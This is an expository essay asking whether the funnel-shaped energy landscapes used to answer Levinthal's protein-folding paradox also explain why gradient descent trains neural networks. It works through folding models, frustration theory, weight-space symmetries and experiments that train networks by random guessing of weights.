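# Levinthal's argument and neural network training: does a funnel-shaped landscape explain why gradient descent works?

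## Two search problems: folding a protein and training a network

In the late 1960s, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal argued that a protein chain has so many possible shapes that searching them at random would take many times the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold in seconds or less. The usual answer to this puzzle, known as Levinthal's paradox, is that a protein's energy slopes overall toward the folded shape, like the sides of a funnel. Training an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, looks like a similar problem. It means choosing values for thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, yet a simple downhill procedure called gradient descent finds good values in a manageable number of steps.

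Some researchers have therefore proposed that a funnel-shaped landscape explains both searches. The data scientist Charles Martin (2017), in *Why Does Deep Learning Not Have a Local Minimum?*, likened network landscapes to the funnelled ones of protein folding, and Hodas and Stinis (2018), in *Doing the impossible*, compared network training directly with Levinthal's paradox. The proposal depends on whether networks have what a protein's funnel requires, namely an overall slope, shallow traps, a single lowest state that is also the goal, and selection of unusual instances. It concerns how people train networks, not how AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's network, predicts protein structures.

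### The protein's search

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules linked end to end in a fixed order. The chain can rotate about many of its bonds, and each combination of rotations gives it a different three-dimensional arrangement, called a conformation. The native state is the folded conformation in which the protein does its work. Chemists can unfold many proteins and return them to mild salt water, where they recover both shape and activity, so for these proteins the chain itself must carry enough information to determine the native state.

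Every conformation has an energy, which is lower when parts of the chain that attract each other are close together. Dill and Chan (1997), in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, define the energy landscape as the free energy of each conformation as a function of the chain's degrees of freedom, such as its bond angles. Free energy is energy adjusted for disorder, here mainly that of the surrounding water. With only two angles, one could draw the landscape as a map with hills and valleys. A real protein has hundreds of angles, but the same terms apply. A valley bottom is a local minimum, and the barrier between two minima is the height the chain must climb on the easiest path from one to the other. The energy for the climb comes from heat, so physicists measure barriers in units of kT, the typical energy of thermal motion at temperature T.

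*Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) describes the most common version of Levinthal's estimate as a standard illustration. In this version, a chain of 101 amino acids has 100 bonds between neighbours, each with three possible states. The chain therefore has 3^100 conformations, or about 5 x 10^47. If it moves to a new one 10^13 times a second, or 3 x 10^20 times a year, going through them all takes about 10^27 years, whereas the universe is a little over 10^10 years old.

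Levinthal's own estimate was far larger. According to the published notes of his talk, *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), a protein of 150 amino acids has about 450 degrees of freedom, 300 of them rotations. Even with angles specified only to about a tenth of a radian, he put the number of possible configurations at 10^300. (Ten values for each rotation would give that figure, though the notes don't show the working.) Since proteins fold in a few seconds, they can pass through at most about 10^8 conformations. Levinthal immediately suggested an explanation, that local interactions form rapidly and then determine the rest of the folding.

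Many authors cite the wrong paper for Levinthal's argument. The usual reference is Levinthal (1968), *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?*, in a French chemistry journal. It is only a summary, because the full text never reached the editors, and it gives neither a count of conformations nor a search time. Zwanzig and colleagues note the mistake in a footnote, and a letter in The Scientist, *Protein Folding*, complains that textbooks have repeated it for years.

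Other versions of the count differ widely. In *The Levinthal paradox*, Karplus (1997) takes 10^70 conformations for a chain of 100 amino acids and gets a search time of 10^52 years. The disagreement hardly matters, because each figure depends on how finely one divides the angles, and in every version the total multiplies with each added bond. The arithmetic is also sound. Zwanzig and colleagues calculated the average time for a chain to reach its fully correct state when every bond flips at random, with no energy advantage for the correct position. For N bonds, each with one correct and v incorrect states, the time is (v + 1)^N divided by the sampling rate, which is essentially Levinthal's estimate. If the estimate misleads, it is because it assumes that all conformations except the correct one are equally good. Dill and Chan draw that assumption as a golf course, a flat landscape with a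 single hole, where nothing guides a ball toward the hole.

### The network's search

Consider a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so 784 numbers. These feed a layer of 50 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A second layer of 50 units does the same to the outputs of the first, and ten output units, one for each digit, do it to the outputs of the second. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The weights are what training adjusts, and there are 784 x 50 + 50 x 50 + 50 x 10 of them, which makes 42,200. (Most networks also add a constant to each unit's sum. Leaving those 110 constants out changes nothing below.)

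At the start the weights are small random numbers and the network's answers are worthless. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the answers are over the training examples. As a function of all 42,200 weights it forms the loss landscape, the counterpart of the protein's energy landscape. The gradient is the list of 42,200 slopes at the current point, one for each weight, each giving how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Gradient descent shifts every weight a small distance in its own downhill direction, then computes the slopes again:

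new weights = old weights − (learning rate) x (gradient)

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the examples takes a lot of computation, so each step usually uses a small random batch of them. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that almost all modern training methods are variants of it. MNIST, the standard collection of digits, has 60,000 training images, so with batches of 100, one pass through them takes 600 steps.

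We can repeat Levinthal's calculation for this network. Weights vary continuously, but even if each could take only two values, fewer than the three states allowed per bond, there would be 2^42,200 settings, or about 10^12,703. Trying them all at 10^13 a second would take about 10^12,683 years. This network is also tiny by current standards. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 400 billion weights. With two values for each, the number of settings would be about 120 billion digits long. The developers trained the model on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches that grew to 134 million tokens, which works out to somewhat more than 10^5 steps. They report no loss spikes, the sudden jumps in error that can disrupt a large training run.

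### What the count leaves out

It is tempting to conclude that network training faces Levinthal's problem in a much worse form. But the size of a space is no measure of how hard it is to find something in it, as a very simple function makes plain. Let f(w) be the sum of the squares of all the coordinates,

f(w) = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + ... + w_n^2,

which is a round bowl with its lowest point at zero. The slope along coordinate w_i is 2w_i. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 therefore replaces w_i with w_i − 0.2w_i, that is, with 0.8w_i. Every coordinate shrinks by the same factor at once, and so does the distance to the bottom. Since 0.8^62 is just under one millionth, 62 steps cut the distance a millionfold. They do so in two dimensions, in 42,200 and in 400 billion. Each step costs more arithmetic when there are more coordinates, but the number of steps stays the same.

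With 42,200 coordinates and two values for each, the bowl has the same 10^12,703 settings as the digit network, and so does a golf course that has height 1 everywhere except in a tiny hole around zero. Gradient descent finishes in a minute on the bowl but never moves on the golf course, where the slope is zero almost everywhere. The number of settings therefore can't be used to distinguish the easiest search from a hopeless one.

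Stretching the bowl does make the search harder. Suppose its steepest direction curves a thousand times more sharply than its shallowest. The learning rate must be small enough not to overshoot in the steep direction, which makes progress along the shallow one slow. At the largest rate that does not overshoot, the millionfold reduction takes about 13,800 steps. That is more than two hundred times as many as before the stretching, but the number of steps still does not depend on the number of dimensions.

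Dill and Chan make the corresponding point about molecules. Thermodynamics textbooks describe many systems with nearly 10^24 degrees of freedom that settle into their stable states quickly enough to observe, and Dill and Chan call Levinthal's paradox a misconception for this reason. That conclusion may be too quick, since other systems with as many degrees of freedom do not settle (window glass never becomes a crystal). Karplus notes more specifically that folding would not be a hard search problem, in the computer scientist's worst-case sense, if each amino acid could find its native position independently of the others. The bowl is easy for the same reason, since no coordinate affects what the others should do. In proteins and in networks the parts do interact, and counting the possible settings does not take those interactions into account.

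How badly a purely random search would do depends on the share of settings that are good, not just on the total number of settings. Levinthal could assume a single native state, so the share was one in 10^300. Networks have no such agreed target. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) makes a Levinthal-style claim that parameter space is far too large for random sampling and that the chance of hitting good weights is vanishingly small. The chance may well be that small for large networks, but this does not follow from the size of the space.

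### Why training ought to get stuck

Levinthal's calculation assumes a random search, so it does not apply to gradient descent. A more serious concern is that gradient descent may settle in a shallow valley, because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current point.

This worry does not apply to the bowl because it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its surface never dips below the surface. For convex functions, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "local derivative information contains global information", and a point with zero slope is a global minimum. Network losses are generally not convex. The smallest example is a network with two weights in a row, one input fixed at 1 and a target output of 1. Its output is w_1 w_2 and its loss is (w_1 w_2 − 1)^2. The loss is 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at (0,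 0), halfway between them, which could not happen in a convex function.

The point (0, 0) is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient there is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. An optimizer that starts exactly at (0, 0) stays there. If it starts at (0.001, 0.001) with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights grow by a factor of about 1.2 per step and pass 0.5 after 35 steps. Saddle points therefore delay training more than they stop it. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) says that gradient descent frequently avoids them and converges to local minima, especially when its steps include some randomness.

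The remaining concern is local minima, where every small change of the weights raises the loss. Far better settings may exist elsewhere, but gradient descent cannot detect them. For a long time researchers expected local minima to keep large networks from training well. This fear motivated elaborate schemes to make training easier, as Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe recall in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014). By then the schemes had turned out to be unnecessary for many tasks. Plain SGD brought the training error close to zero, and one of the networks in their study misclassified only 94 of 10,000 new digits. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of the physicist John Hopfield, concludes from such successes that "our intuitions about optimization in high dimensional spaces were wrong".

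Theory does not yet fully explain why training rarely gets stuck. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that networks optimize better than classical approaches can guarantee or explain. Lavie and colleagues offer two partial explanations. First, in spaces of very high dimension, bad local minima may be rare and saddle points common. Second, many networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. This seems to make the landscape smoother and connect its low regions.

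Overparameterization cannot fully explain why gradient descent works, though. As a rough test, a network is overparameterized if its weights far outnumber its training examples, and the digit network has only 42,200 weights for 60,000 images. Large language models have far fewer weights relative to their data. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives figures for 257 of them. Among conventional ("dense") models with 10 to 100 billion weights, the median was about 210 training tokens per weight. Each token is something to predict, so a model trained on that many cannot fit its data exactly, yet it still trains well. These models are far beyond the interpolation threshold, which is the amount of data per weight above which a given training method no longer fits every example.

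SGD's success may also be less general than it looks. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only networks that perform very well. Engineers had already searched through many designs and settings, and may have kept only those that SGD can handle. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) add in *Git Re-Basin* that SGD is noticeably less robust in other non-convex problems, such as trajectory optimization and recommender systems. High dimension alone apparently does not explain why networks are trainable.

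### Many copies of every solution

One difference from proteins, which can be seen without an experiment, is that a network can compute exactly the same function at different points in weight space. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer of the digit network, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point. The next layer still adds up the same numbers, only in a different order, so the function doesn't change. Ainsworth and colleagues credit this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

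Fifty units can be ordered in 50! ways, about 3 x 10^64, and the two hidden layers can be reordered independently. Unless some units are identical, every solution has 50! x 50!, or about 10^129, equivalent copies. The number grows very fast with width. Ainsworth and colleagues give 10^3,498 for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For comparison, they estimate that the observable universe contains 10^82 atoms.

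Doubling all the weights coming into a ReLU unit and halving all those going out also leaves what the network computes unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such factor for each hidden unit. The digit network has 100 hidden units, so each of its solutions extends into a continuous surface with 100 dimensions. Reordering the units, by contrast, makes separate copies and does not by itself connect them, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out.

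The copies do not make random search feasible. *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth* (2018) gives a formula for the number of different functions a network can compute when each of its W weights has V possible values. That number is at most about V^W divided by the factorials of the hidden-layer sizes. For the digit network with two-valued weights, this reduces the count from 10^12,703 to 10^12,574. If all the good settings were copies of a single one, a random search would still need about 10^12,574 trials.

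A protein has one native state, and a funnel leads to it from almost everywhere. A network has many equivalent solutions, because reordering its hidden units doesn't change what it computes. If gradient descent takes a network from some starting point to a solution, then starting with the hidden units reordered and using the same batches will lead to a reordered copy of that solution. Each copy is reached from equally many starting points, so most starting points can't lead to the same copy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the large number of solutions as one reason SGD finds good ones so easily, since different random starts lead to different networks that all perform well. If a network's loss landscape has a funnel at all, it has either an enormous number of identical funnels or one that leads to a large family of solutions with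 no single lowest point.

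## How the protein paradox was answered

### A small penalty for each wrong bond

Zwanzig and colleagues answered Levinthal with a model in which every wrong bond costs a little energy. The chain has N bonds. Each has one correct state, the one it takes in the native state, and v incorrect states, each of which costs an extra energy U. The bonds flip at random and independently of one another. An incorrect bond becomes correct at a rate k1, and a correct bond becomes incorrect at a rate k0. The energy penalty and the number of ways to be wrong fix the ratio of these rates:

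K = k0/k1 = v exp(−U/kT)

With no penalty, K equals v. A larger penalty makes K smaller, because correct bonds then go wrong less often. The average time before the whole chain is correct for the first time is approximately

time = (1 + K)^N / (N k0)

This formula follows from how the chain spends its time over a very long period. Each bond is correct for a fraction 1/(1 + K) of the time, so all N are correct together for a fraction 1/(1 + K)^N. Each spell in the fully correct state lasts 1/(N k0) on average, since any of the N bonds can end it. The average time from one spell to the next is the average length of a spell divided by the fraction of time the chain spends in the fully correct state.

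Zwanzig and colleagues drew their graph for N = 100, v = 2 and k1 = 10^9 per second. With those values the formula gives:

| Penalty U | K | 1 + K | Mean time to the fully correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 x 10^28 years |
| 1 kT | 0.74 | 1.74 | 380,000 years |
| 2 kT | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 kT | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.3 microseconds |

The top row shows Levinthal's search, slightly slower than in the usual version because these bonds flip less often. A penalty of 2 kT cuts the time to a second without removing any conformations. In effect, it reduces the number of choices per bond from 3 to 1.27, and the time falls so much because that number is raised to the hundredth power.

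The result does not depend much on the model's assumptions. The flipping rate k1 is arbitrary, but changing it by a few orders of magnitude moves the penalty needed for one-second folding only a little above or below 2 kT. The starting point also hardly matters, because even a chain that starts almost correct will probably move further from the correct structure before reaching it. The model may also help explain why proteins fold at such different speeds. Measured folding times range from microseconds to hours, according to *Life in Phases*, and in the model, raising the penalty from 2 to 3 kT changes the time by a factor of 700,000.

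However, the folding time still grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With a bias of 2 kT, going from 100 bonds to 200 raises it from 0.9 seconds to about 375 years. Increasing the bias to 3 kT cuts the longer chain's time to about 9 milliseconds, but no fixed bias works for chains of every length. Real proteins partly avoid this problem. Larger proteins tend to divide into separate compact domains, which makes folding less complex (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025, *How Do Proteins Fold?*).

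A more serious limitation is that the model treats each bond independently. The correct state has the lower energy whatever state the other bonds are in, as in the round bowl. In a real protein, two distant parts of the chain attract each other only once they meet, which requires many of the bonds between them to be correct at the same time. Zwanzig and colleagues did not expect their model to be directly useful in the theory of folding. The model shows that a weak bias is enough to avoid the long search Levinthal calculated, but it does not explain where a protein's bias comes from.

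### Why entropy matters

At 2 kT, the chain in this model quickly settles at about 21 wrong bonds out of 100, even though correcting a bond always lowers the energy. At that level, bonds go wrong as fast as others are corrected. The chain then reaches the native state only when a rare fluctuation makes all the bonds correct at once.

Entropy, which is k times the logarithm of the number of available conformations, holds the chain back. There are 200 conformations with exactly one wrong bond, since any of 100 bonds can be wrong in either of two ways, but only one conformation with none. Correcting the last bond therefore lowers the energy by 2 kT but also lowers the entropy by k ln 200, or 5.3 k. The free energy, which is the energy minus temperature times entropy, rises by 3.3 kT. At a fixed temperature the chain tends toward low free energy, so near the native state it drifts away from the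 bottom of the energy slope.

Funnel diagrams can hide this effect. Dill and Chan explain that a funnel's height represents the free energy of a conformation excluding the chain's entropy, which appears as the funnel's width. A funnel that slopes smoothly all the way down can therefore still have a free-energy barrier if it narrows faster than it deepens.

Entropy also makes the native state of the 1992 model unstable. At 2 kT the chain reaches it within about a second, stays for about 40 trillionths of a second and leaves. Zwanzig later added an energy bonus for the fully correct chain. By the formula above, the bonus would have to be about 24 kT for the chain to spend half its time folded.

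In *Local Interactions and the Optimization of Protein Folding*, Doyle, Simons and colleagues (1997) replaced this sudden bonus with interactions that depend on many bonds at once and grow stronger as the chain approaches the native state. They kept the total energy of the native state fixed and varied how much of it came from single bonds. A larger share from single bonds made folding faster but the native state less stable. They then raised the energy by 6 kT at one point on the slope, two bonds short of the native state. With that bump in place, steepening the slope by strengthening the single-bond bias beyond a certain level slowed folding.

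### Frustration and the glass temperature

Real landscapes have many bumps. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues, 1995) treats them statistically. It describes each conformation by its similarity n to the native state, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (native). The energies of conformations with the same n scatter around an average E(n) with a typical spread ΔE(n), called the roughness. In a funnel, E(n) falls as n rises, whereas on a golf course it stays flat until the chain reaches the native state.

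Physicists attribute roughness to frustration, which occurs when no arrangement can satisfy every interaction at once. The standard example is the spin glass, a magnetic alloy in which some pairs of atoms, at random, tend to point in the same direction and others in opposite directions. In a protein, bringing two water-repelling amino acids together may also bring their water-attracting neighbours into the same place. Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes proposed that natural proteins have few such conflicts in their native state, and called this the principle of minimal frustration.

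Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with chains of 27 beads, of two types, on a cubic grid. A contact between beads of the same type is strong, with energy −3, and one between different types is weak, with energy −1. The most compact shape is a cube with 28 contacts. One sequence can fold into a cube in which all 28 contacts are strong, for a total energy of −84. Most of its next-best conformations share between 18 and 26 contacts with that cube, so a chain that falls into one of them is already nearly folded. Another sequence has four weak contacts even in its best cube, which has energy −76. Some of its next-best conformations share only 4 to 12 contacts with that cube, and a chain stuck in one of them must unfold almost completely before it can reach the best one.

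The theory combines slope, roughness and entropy in a single free energy:

F(n) = E(n) − ΔE(n)²/(2kT) − T S(n)

Here S(n) is the entropy of all conformations with similarity n. The first term favours the native state and the last favours the unfolded one. The middle term arises because a chain on a rough landscape spends most of its time in conformations with lower energy than average.

At high temperature F has one minimum, among unfolded conformations, and at low temperature it has one near the native state. In between it has both. The folding temperature T_f is the temperature at which the two carry equal weight. Suppose that the native state is a single conformation, with an energy gap G between it and the average unfolded one. If S and ΔE are the entropy and roughness of the unfolded state, setting the two free energies equal gives

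T_f = [G + √(G² − 2SΔE²/k)] / (2S)

A larger gap raises the folding temperature and more roughness lowers it.

Roughness also slows the chain down. At moderate temperatures, the time to escape from a typical trap is about exp((ΔE/kT)²) times the time of one large movement of the chain. If ΔE is 2 kT, that factor is 55. If ΔE is 4 kT, it is 9 million. As the temperature falls, escape becomes slower until the chain freezes into one of a few low-energy conformations, much as a cooling liquid turns into glass. This happens at the glass temperature

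T_g = √(ΔE²/(2kS))

Each amino acid in a compact chain has roughly 1.5 possible positions, so a compact chain of 100 has about 4 x 10^17 (1.5^100) conformations. At the glass temperature, escaping a trap takes about that many movements. The protein therefore faces the same search problem Levinthal described, in a smaller space, even though the landscape is no longer flat.

A protein has to fold at a temperature low enough for the native state to be stable but high enough for the chain to keep moving, so T_f must be above T_g. Bryngelson and colleagues report simulations of six bead sequences, which show what happens when T_f is not above T_g. Temperatures are in the model's own units, and the folding time is the shortest found at any temperature.

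| Sequence | Lowest energy | Shortest folding time (million steps) | T_f | T_g | T_f / T_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | −84 | 20 | 1.285 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 004 | −84 | 16 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.31 |
| 005 | −82 | 23 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| 006 | −80 | 52 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| 007 | −80 | 93 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| 013 | −76 | 97 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.82 |

Sequences 004 and 005 differ in one bead. The glass temperature hardly varies between sequences, because it depends mostly on the chain's composition, while the folding temperature depends on the exact order of the beads. The last three sequences can reach their lowest state fairly quickly when warm, but they don't stay there. At temperatures low enough for them to stay folded, they are below their glass temperature, which in these simulations means folding takes more than half a billion steps.

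### Hard in general, easy for natural proteins

Finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the chain's length, and computer scientists generally believe that none exists. Bryngelson and colleagues argue that this limit probably applies to molecules as well as to computers. If so, some amino acid sequences can't reach their lowest-energy state in any reasonable time, in a cell or in a test tube.

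But NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so the proof doesn't show how common the hard sequences are or whether any natural protein is among them. Natural proteins might stop in a state that is not the lowest-energy state, or they might belong to a subset of sequences for which the search is easy. The proof doesn't rule out either possibility, though Bryngelson and colleagues favour the second. *Protein Folding: Seeing Is Deceiving* (2021) also calls such proofs misleading because they start from elegant but overly general models of folding.

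Random sequences test the need for minimal frustration more directly, because if any chain of amino acids folded reliably, minimal frustration would be unnecessary. By 1995 experiments on random and designed chains had shown that most settle into several different structures. Parra, Komives and colleagues (2025), in *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine*, explain why with two imaginary chains of 100 amino acids. In the first, all the amino acids are the same, so every compact shape has about the same energy. The second is a random mixture, in which almost every compact shape puts some incompatible amino acids together. Either chain would freeze into many different shapes when cooled.

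Simulations suggest that random sequences that fold are unusual but not impossible. Karplus describes 200 random 27-bead chains, of which at least 30 found their native state. They needed about 5 x 10^7 steps, in a space of some 10^16 conformations. Parra and colleagues' conclusion that a random chain has "no possibility of encoding a robust structural form" therefore seems too strong. However, the proportion that folded can't be applied to real molecules, because the simulated chains are much shorter than most proteins and move on a grid.

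Evolution selected natural proteins that fold, because organisms whose proteins would not fold left fewer descendants. Selection does not remove every conflict, because a protein also has to do something once it has folded. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (Gianni, Freiberger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Im7, a small protein that must bind a toxin. The requirements of binding leave some conflicts in its structure, and as it folds it passes through an intermediate with contacts that the native state lacks.

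Parra and colleagues also compare proteins with neural networks, but they consider a different landscape from the one training explores. Their example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which units switch on and off and the connections between them store patterns. Given part of a pattern, the network settles into the full pattern. If it stores too many patterns for its size, they conflict, and the network freezes, as a spin glass does, in meaningless states. This landscape is a function of the units' activity, with the connections fixed, whereas training changes the connections. A funnel in a Hopfield network therefore isn't evidence that the loss landscape has one.

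### One pathway or many

Theory and simulations had made funnels plausible, but in 1997 Karplus wrote that there was not yet direct evidence that a simple funnel described any specific protein. Most of the evidence since then is indirect. Gianni and colleagues point to the transition state, the set of conformations at the top of the free-energy barrier. Funnel theory predicts that these conformations already largely resemble the native structure, and experiments on several proteins agree. Proteins with the same structure but quite different sequences also have similar transition states, and models with perfectly smooth funnels generally predict those states well.

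The main rival is the foldon model. In *The nature of protein folding pathways*, Englander and Mayne (2014) argue that proteins fold in units of about 20 amino acids, called foldons. These form one after another in a fixed order, each providing a surface on which the next can form. This would also answer Levinthal's argument. With three states per amino acid, a unit of 20 has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, conformations. Even a blind search, trying 10^13 conformations per second, would go through them in less than a millisecond.

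Their evidence comes from hydrogen exchange. Hydrogen atoms along a protein's backbone swap with hydrogen in the surrounding water unless folded structure protects them. The experimenters first replace these atoms with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and let the protein start folding. After a chosen time, they briefly expose it to conditions in which unprotected deuterium quickly swaps for ordinary hydrogen. Then they cut the protein into pieces and weigh them. Pieces that had folded before the exposure are heavier because they kept their deuterium.

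For ribonuclease H, an enzyme of 155 amino acids, this method showed a clear folding order. One helix and a neighbouring strand formed first, followed by a second helix and strand, then another helical region and finally the two ends of the chain. More than 95 percent of the molecules went through the same steps. *Tracing a protein's folding pathway over evolutionary time using ancestral sequence reconstruction* (2018) used the same kind of experiment on reconstructed ancestors of the enzyme and found that the structure of the main intermediate had lasted for three billion years.

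Cytochrome c, a protein that carries electrons in cells, at first seemed to support many pathways. In early experiments, only about half of the molecules formed the helices at their two ends within the first 12 milliseconds. Englander and Mayne attributed this to two flaws in the method. The protein was concentrated enough to clump together, and the labeling pulse lasted 50 milliseconds, long enough for many half-folded molecules to unfold and lose their deuterium. The intermediate unfolded about 12 times a second, so around 45 percent of the molecules would have unfolded at least once during the pulse, compared with 11 percent during a 10-millisecond pulse. When they repeated the experiment with a short pulse and a dilute solution, all the molecules formed the two helices first.

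Englander and Mayne also use Zwanzig's result to argue against the funnel. They consider a bias of 2 kT unreasonable for a single amino acid, which has many wrong partners and few right ones. A whole foldon docking onto another could easily supply that much, because it can make many contacts at once. This is a good objection to a literal reading of the 1992 model, but a weaker one to the theory of Bryngelson and colleagues, which requires only that native contacts lower the energy on average.

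The speed of cytochrome c's first folding step is a bigger problem for that theory. Bryngelson and colleagues expected distinct pathways mainly in chains that turn glassy before they finish folding, and they expected those chains to be slow. Cytochrome c takes its first step in twelve milliseconds, which is hardly slow for a protein. But Englander and Mayne concede that the search inside each foldon probably follows many routes, as funnel theorists say. They also complain that a funnel diagram is compatible with any realistic way of folding, including a single pathway. If they are right, hydrogen exchange results cannot refute the funnel, but the funnel also explains little about how a particular protein folds.

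Funnel theorists did not accept that proteins follow a single path. After *Clash between energy landscape theory and foldon-dependent protein folding* (2017) appeared in PNAS, a letter followed, titled *Theory, simulations, and experiments show that proteins fold by multiple pathways*. Part of the case rests on detailed computer simulations. According to *Dissecting Multiple Pathways in the Relaxation Dynamics of Helix <==> Coil Transitions* (2021), no two simulated molecules take exactly the same route atom by atom, and small proteins still show several routes after similar conformations are grouped together. Only the grouped result bears on the dispute, because a supporter of foldons could accept that routes differ atom by atom.

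Some of the disagreement may be about the level of detail. Rollins and Dill (2014), in *General Mechanism of Two-State Protein Folding Kinetics*, proposed a "Foldon Funnel Model" in which pieces of structure form in sequence while individual molecules still take many routes. Its free-energy landscape looks more like a volcano than a simple funnel, because a molecule must climb to a rim before it descends.

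In their review, Bustamante and colleagues call the controversy unresolved and criticize both sides. They argue that a funnel with very many routes should lead many molecules into traps. (Minimal frustration is meant to prevent this, so the objection applies mainly to rough funnels.) They also note that the foldon model rests on few proteins and on measurements of whole populations. Since no one can make all the molecules start folding at exactly the same time, an apparent intermediate might be a shift in the mix of unfolded shapes. They recommend following single molecules, for example by holding one protein between two laser-trapped beads and recording each change of shape. One such experiment, on the protein calmodulin, has already revealed several partly folded states and a misfolded one.

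Which side is right matters little for a comparison with neural networks, because both agree that a protein needs an energetic bias toward its native state. They disagree about whether the bias acts on single amino acids or on groups of them, and about how many folding routes it allows.

### Four tests for a funnel in network training

The protein answer has four parts, and each is a test for anyone who says that network training works for the same reason.

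A protein's energy landscape has an overall slope. The average energy falls as the chain becomes more like its native state, even while the chain is still far from it. For a network to have the same kind of slope, the average loss would have to fall as the weights move from ordinary starting points toward a solution. A slope right next to the solution is not enough, because a flat landscape with one hole, like a golf course, also slopes at the hole.

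A protein can escape shallow traps, with barriers of a few kT, and it folds well if its folding temperature T_f is above its glass transition temperature T_g. Training has no temperature in this strict sense, and the closest equivalent is the randomness of the batches combined with the step size. Barriers between minima therefore need to be absent or low enough for those steps to cross. If networks behaved like a glass, training would keep slowing down, and different runs would get stuck at different losses.

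Most small proteins have a single state of lowest free energy, which is also the state in which they work. A comparable network would have a single solution with the lowest training loss, apart from the equivalent copies that every solution has, and it would be the solution people want. But training is meant to make a network do well on new examples, and the lowest training loss doesn't guarantee that.

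Most random amino acid sequences do not fold reliably, and evolution selected the exceptions. If the same were true of neural networks, most networks would be hard to train, or most data sets hard to train on, and engineers would have kept the rare combinations that work. This test can fail even if the landscape is a perfect funnel, because a round bowl is easy to descend without anyone having selected it. If networks of almost any design can be trained on almost any data, including data with no pattern in it, then minimal frustration is not why training works.

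## What random sampling of weights shows

A protein's single native state is far too rare to find by random search. Researchers can estimate the share of a neural network's weight settings that are good by drawing weights at random. If that share were large, random search would succeed, so training would not need a funnel.

### Training by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained small networks by a blind search called Guess & Check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training examples, and redraws all the weights if the network gets any example wrong. According to slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network was LeNet, an early design for classifying images, with more than 10,000 weights, and it was trained on 2 to 32 examples to tell two kinds of image apart.

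The training sets had to be this small because of the cost. A coin flip classifies one image correctly half the time and n images correctly with probability 1/2^n. With ten classes instead of two, the probability is 1/10^n. If random networks did no better than that, the average number of guesses would be:

| Training examples | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 10^16 |
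| 32 | 4.3 billion | 10^32 |
| 100 | 1.3 x 10^30 | 10^100 |

At Levinthal's rate of 10^13 trials a second, 100 examples in two classes would already take about four billion years.

Random networks behave differently from coin flips, however. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, note that some of these networks give nearly every image the same answer, which can make them worse than coin flips on very small training sets. On larger sets they do better. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 guessed networks that classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 correctly, and on new images these networks were right 82.8 percent of the time. A seventeenth training image would therefore rule out only about 17 percent of them on average, multiplying the number of guesses needed by about 1.2, compared with 2 for coin flips.

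The expected number of guesses also has an upper limit if some setting of the weights follows the true rule exactly. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that this limit is 1/p, where p is the chance of drawing such a network. The limit holds for any number of examples, because a network that follows the rule fits them all. This makes guessing practical for very simple rules, but p may be far too small for guessing to help with complicated ones.

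### Typical solutions and the ones SGD finds

Chiang and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well the guessed networks classified new images. Fitting the training examples didn't guarantee good results, since their LeNet could do so and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. They found that guessed networks did about as well as networks trained with SGD, and concluded that good solutions occupy more of weight space than bad ones, which they called the volume hypothesis.

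The comparison depended on matching networks with similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD did much better without this matching, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher loss. Peleg and Hein also found that starting weights drawn between −1 and 1 give this network very large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes and SGD stops improving. SGD reached 83.6 percent on the two digits from those weights, barely more than guessing weights did, and 96.3 percent from the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use. The change didn't improve guessing, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't alter its predicted labels.

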